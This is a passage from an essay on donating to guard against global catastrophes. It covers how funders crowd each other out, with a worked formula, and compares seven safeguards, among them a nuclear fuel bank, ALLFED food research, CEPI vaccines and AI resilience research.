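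Philanthropists can mostly ignore this problem. It arises when projects are very numerous or large compared with the economy, and Martin and Pindyck accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for a few small ones. CEPI's five-year plan costs $720 million a year, about 0.0025% of American GDP, so a foundation can compare it with the fuel bank without modelling the whole economy. The argument matters more for governments seriously considering proposals to spend several percent of GDP on AI risk alone.

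Extinction also differs from lost income in that success against one danger makes work on another more valuable, because removing one danger helps only if humanity survives the other. If two independent dangers each have a 20% chance of ending humanity, the chance of survival is 64%. Removing one raises it to 80%, a gain of 16 percentage points, and removing the other then adds 20. But if each danger has a 1% chance, the gains are 0.99 and 1.00 points, so a donor who accepts such estimates can treat the two separately.

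### When other funders respond

Landsburg treats everyone else's giving as fixed, but funders respond to one another. Suppose a large funder has 80 units to give and a smaller donor has 20. The large funder wants 60% of all the money in the field to go to prevention and 40% to response. If the donor splits the money equally, the large funder gives 50 to prevention and 30 to response. If the donor gives everything to prevention, the large funder gives 40 to each. Either way, prevention gets 60 and response gets 40, so the donor's choice between spreading and concentrating doesn't change the totals.

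More generally, if a share *d* of a gift causes another funder to withdraw the same amount, then:

effect per dollar = (1 − *d*) × *v* + *d* × *w*

Here *v* is the good a dollar does at the chosen project, and *w* is the good it does wherever the other funder sends it instead. If *v* is 10, *w* is 4 and *d* is 0.7, the effect is 5.8. A project worth 7 per dollar is then the better choice if no other funder would fund it.

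Little is known about *d* for catastrophic risks, and the best evidence comes from cases where a funder withdrew. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund cut its support for ALLFED, other donors did not make up the difference in time to prevent large cuts. CEPI replaced less than a tenth of the money that the US government cancelled for Moderna's bird flu vaccine. These cases show that funders do not fill every gap, but they do not prove that *d* is small, because funders might still readily spend less when somebody else fills a gap first.

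A donor can make other funders less likely to withdraw by making a gift conditional. Governments could not use Buffett's matching offer as an excuse to withdraw, and Tallinn's offer to ALLFED works in a similar way. A donor who does not want to set conditions can ask the largest funder in the field what it would do if the gift went ahead.

Small donors are also useful because they can disagree with Coefficient about what to fund. If they all copy its choices, any mistake in its research affects their money too. A donor who knows a subject well and gives everything to a project that Coefficient has overlooked follows Landsburg's advice and still makes the field more diverse. A donor without that knowledge who simply picks something different may be funding a project that Coefficient was right to reject.

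### The seven cases compared

The independence column considers whether each safeguard could still work if the main plan had failed.

| Case | When it pays off | Size | Independence from the main plan | Evidence of effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel bank | A supplier cuts a country off, or a government decides against enrichment | About $157 million pledged | Fairly high in a dispute with one supplier, but shipments cross Russia or China | No sales, and no proof that it changed a government's plans | It can influence few governments |
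| Food research (ALLFED) | Harvests fail around the world | About $1 million spent in 2024 | High for the foods, lower for the trade and government they need | Mostly models; some foods already in production | Somebody has to carry out the plan |
| Vaccines and pandemic bonds | A dangerous outbreak begins | $3.6 billion plan for CEPI; up to $425 million of cover from investors | Moderate, because candidates can share a target and governments can block exports | Probable time savings in real outbreaks; the bonds paid late | Trials are slow, and so were the bonds' triggers |
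| Grants for when prevention fails (Founders Pledge) | A nuclear war has begun but could still stay limited | $1.68 million in 2025, of which $400,000 was plainly for this purpose | Uncertain, because distrust can both start a war and prolong it | One account of a useful warning, from before any fighting | Leaders may take more risks |
| Several worldviews (Coefficient Giving) | The funder was wrong about what matters | Over $1 billion in 2025 | High between causes, low for the money and the judgement behind them | Good for some health grants, little for the division itself | It insures the funder more than the world |
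| Endowments in AI shares | AI advances quickly and its companies prosper | $112 billion promised by Anthropic's founders, at the offer price | Low if a disaster ruins the companies | A large gain since 2021, but weak correlations in earlier data | The money may vanish when most needed |
| AI resilience and alternative safety research | Dangerous abilities spread, or current methods of control fail | Over $130 million in preparation, and over £27 million awarded | Mixed, because methods differ but many need time and the companies' cooperation | Too early to tell | Some funders profit from the technology |

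The cases differ most in whom they protect, from countries that lose their fuel supplier to funders that may have chosen the wrong cause. AI shares are the largest sum in the table, but they protect nobody until the owner sells them and spends the money on something useful, so their value doesn't show how much safety they provide.

They also differ in how soon they have to work. A country with fuel in its reactor can wait months for a delivery from Kazakhstan. A vaccine that arrives months late can still save many lives, but a plan for ending a nuclear war may be useless after a day.

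The evidence is thin in nearly every case because the situation in which the money would matter most has not happened. Vaccines are the main exception, because researchers can test them in smaller outbreaks. Testing crops in growth chambers and ceasefire plans in war games would add some evidence, but neither would show whether a government could act during a disaster.

Five of the seven depend on governments to let the uranium through, distribute the food, approve and share the vaccine, answer the call for a ceasefire, or act on an alarm about a new virus. The other two depend on technology fortunes, as do ALLFED and the OpenAI Foundation. A donor who supported all seven would therefore have far fewer than seven independent protections. A war that closed ports could hold up fuel, food and vaccines together, and a long slump in technology shares could shrink four of the budgets in the same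 year.
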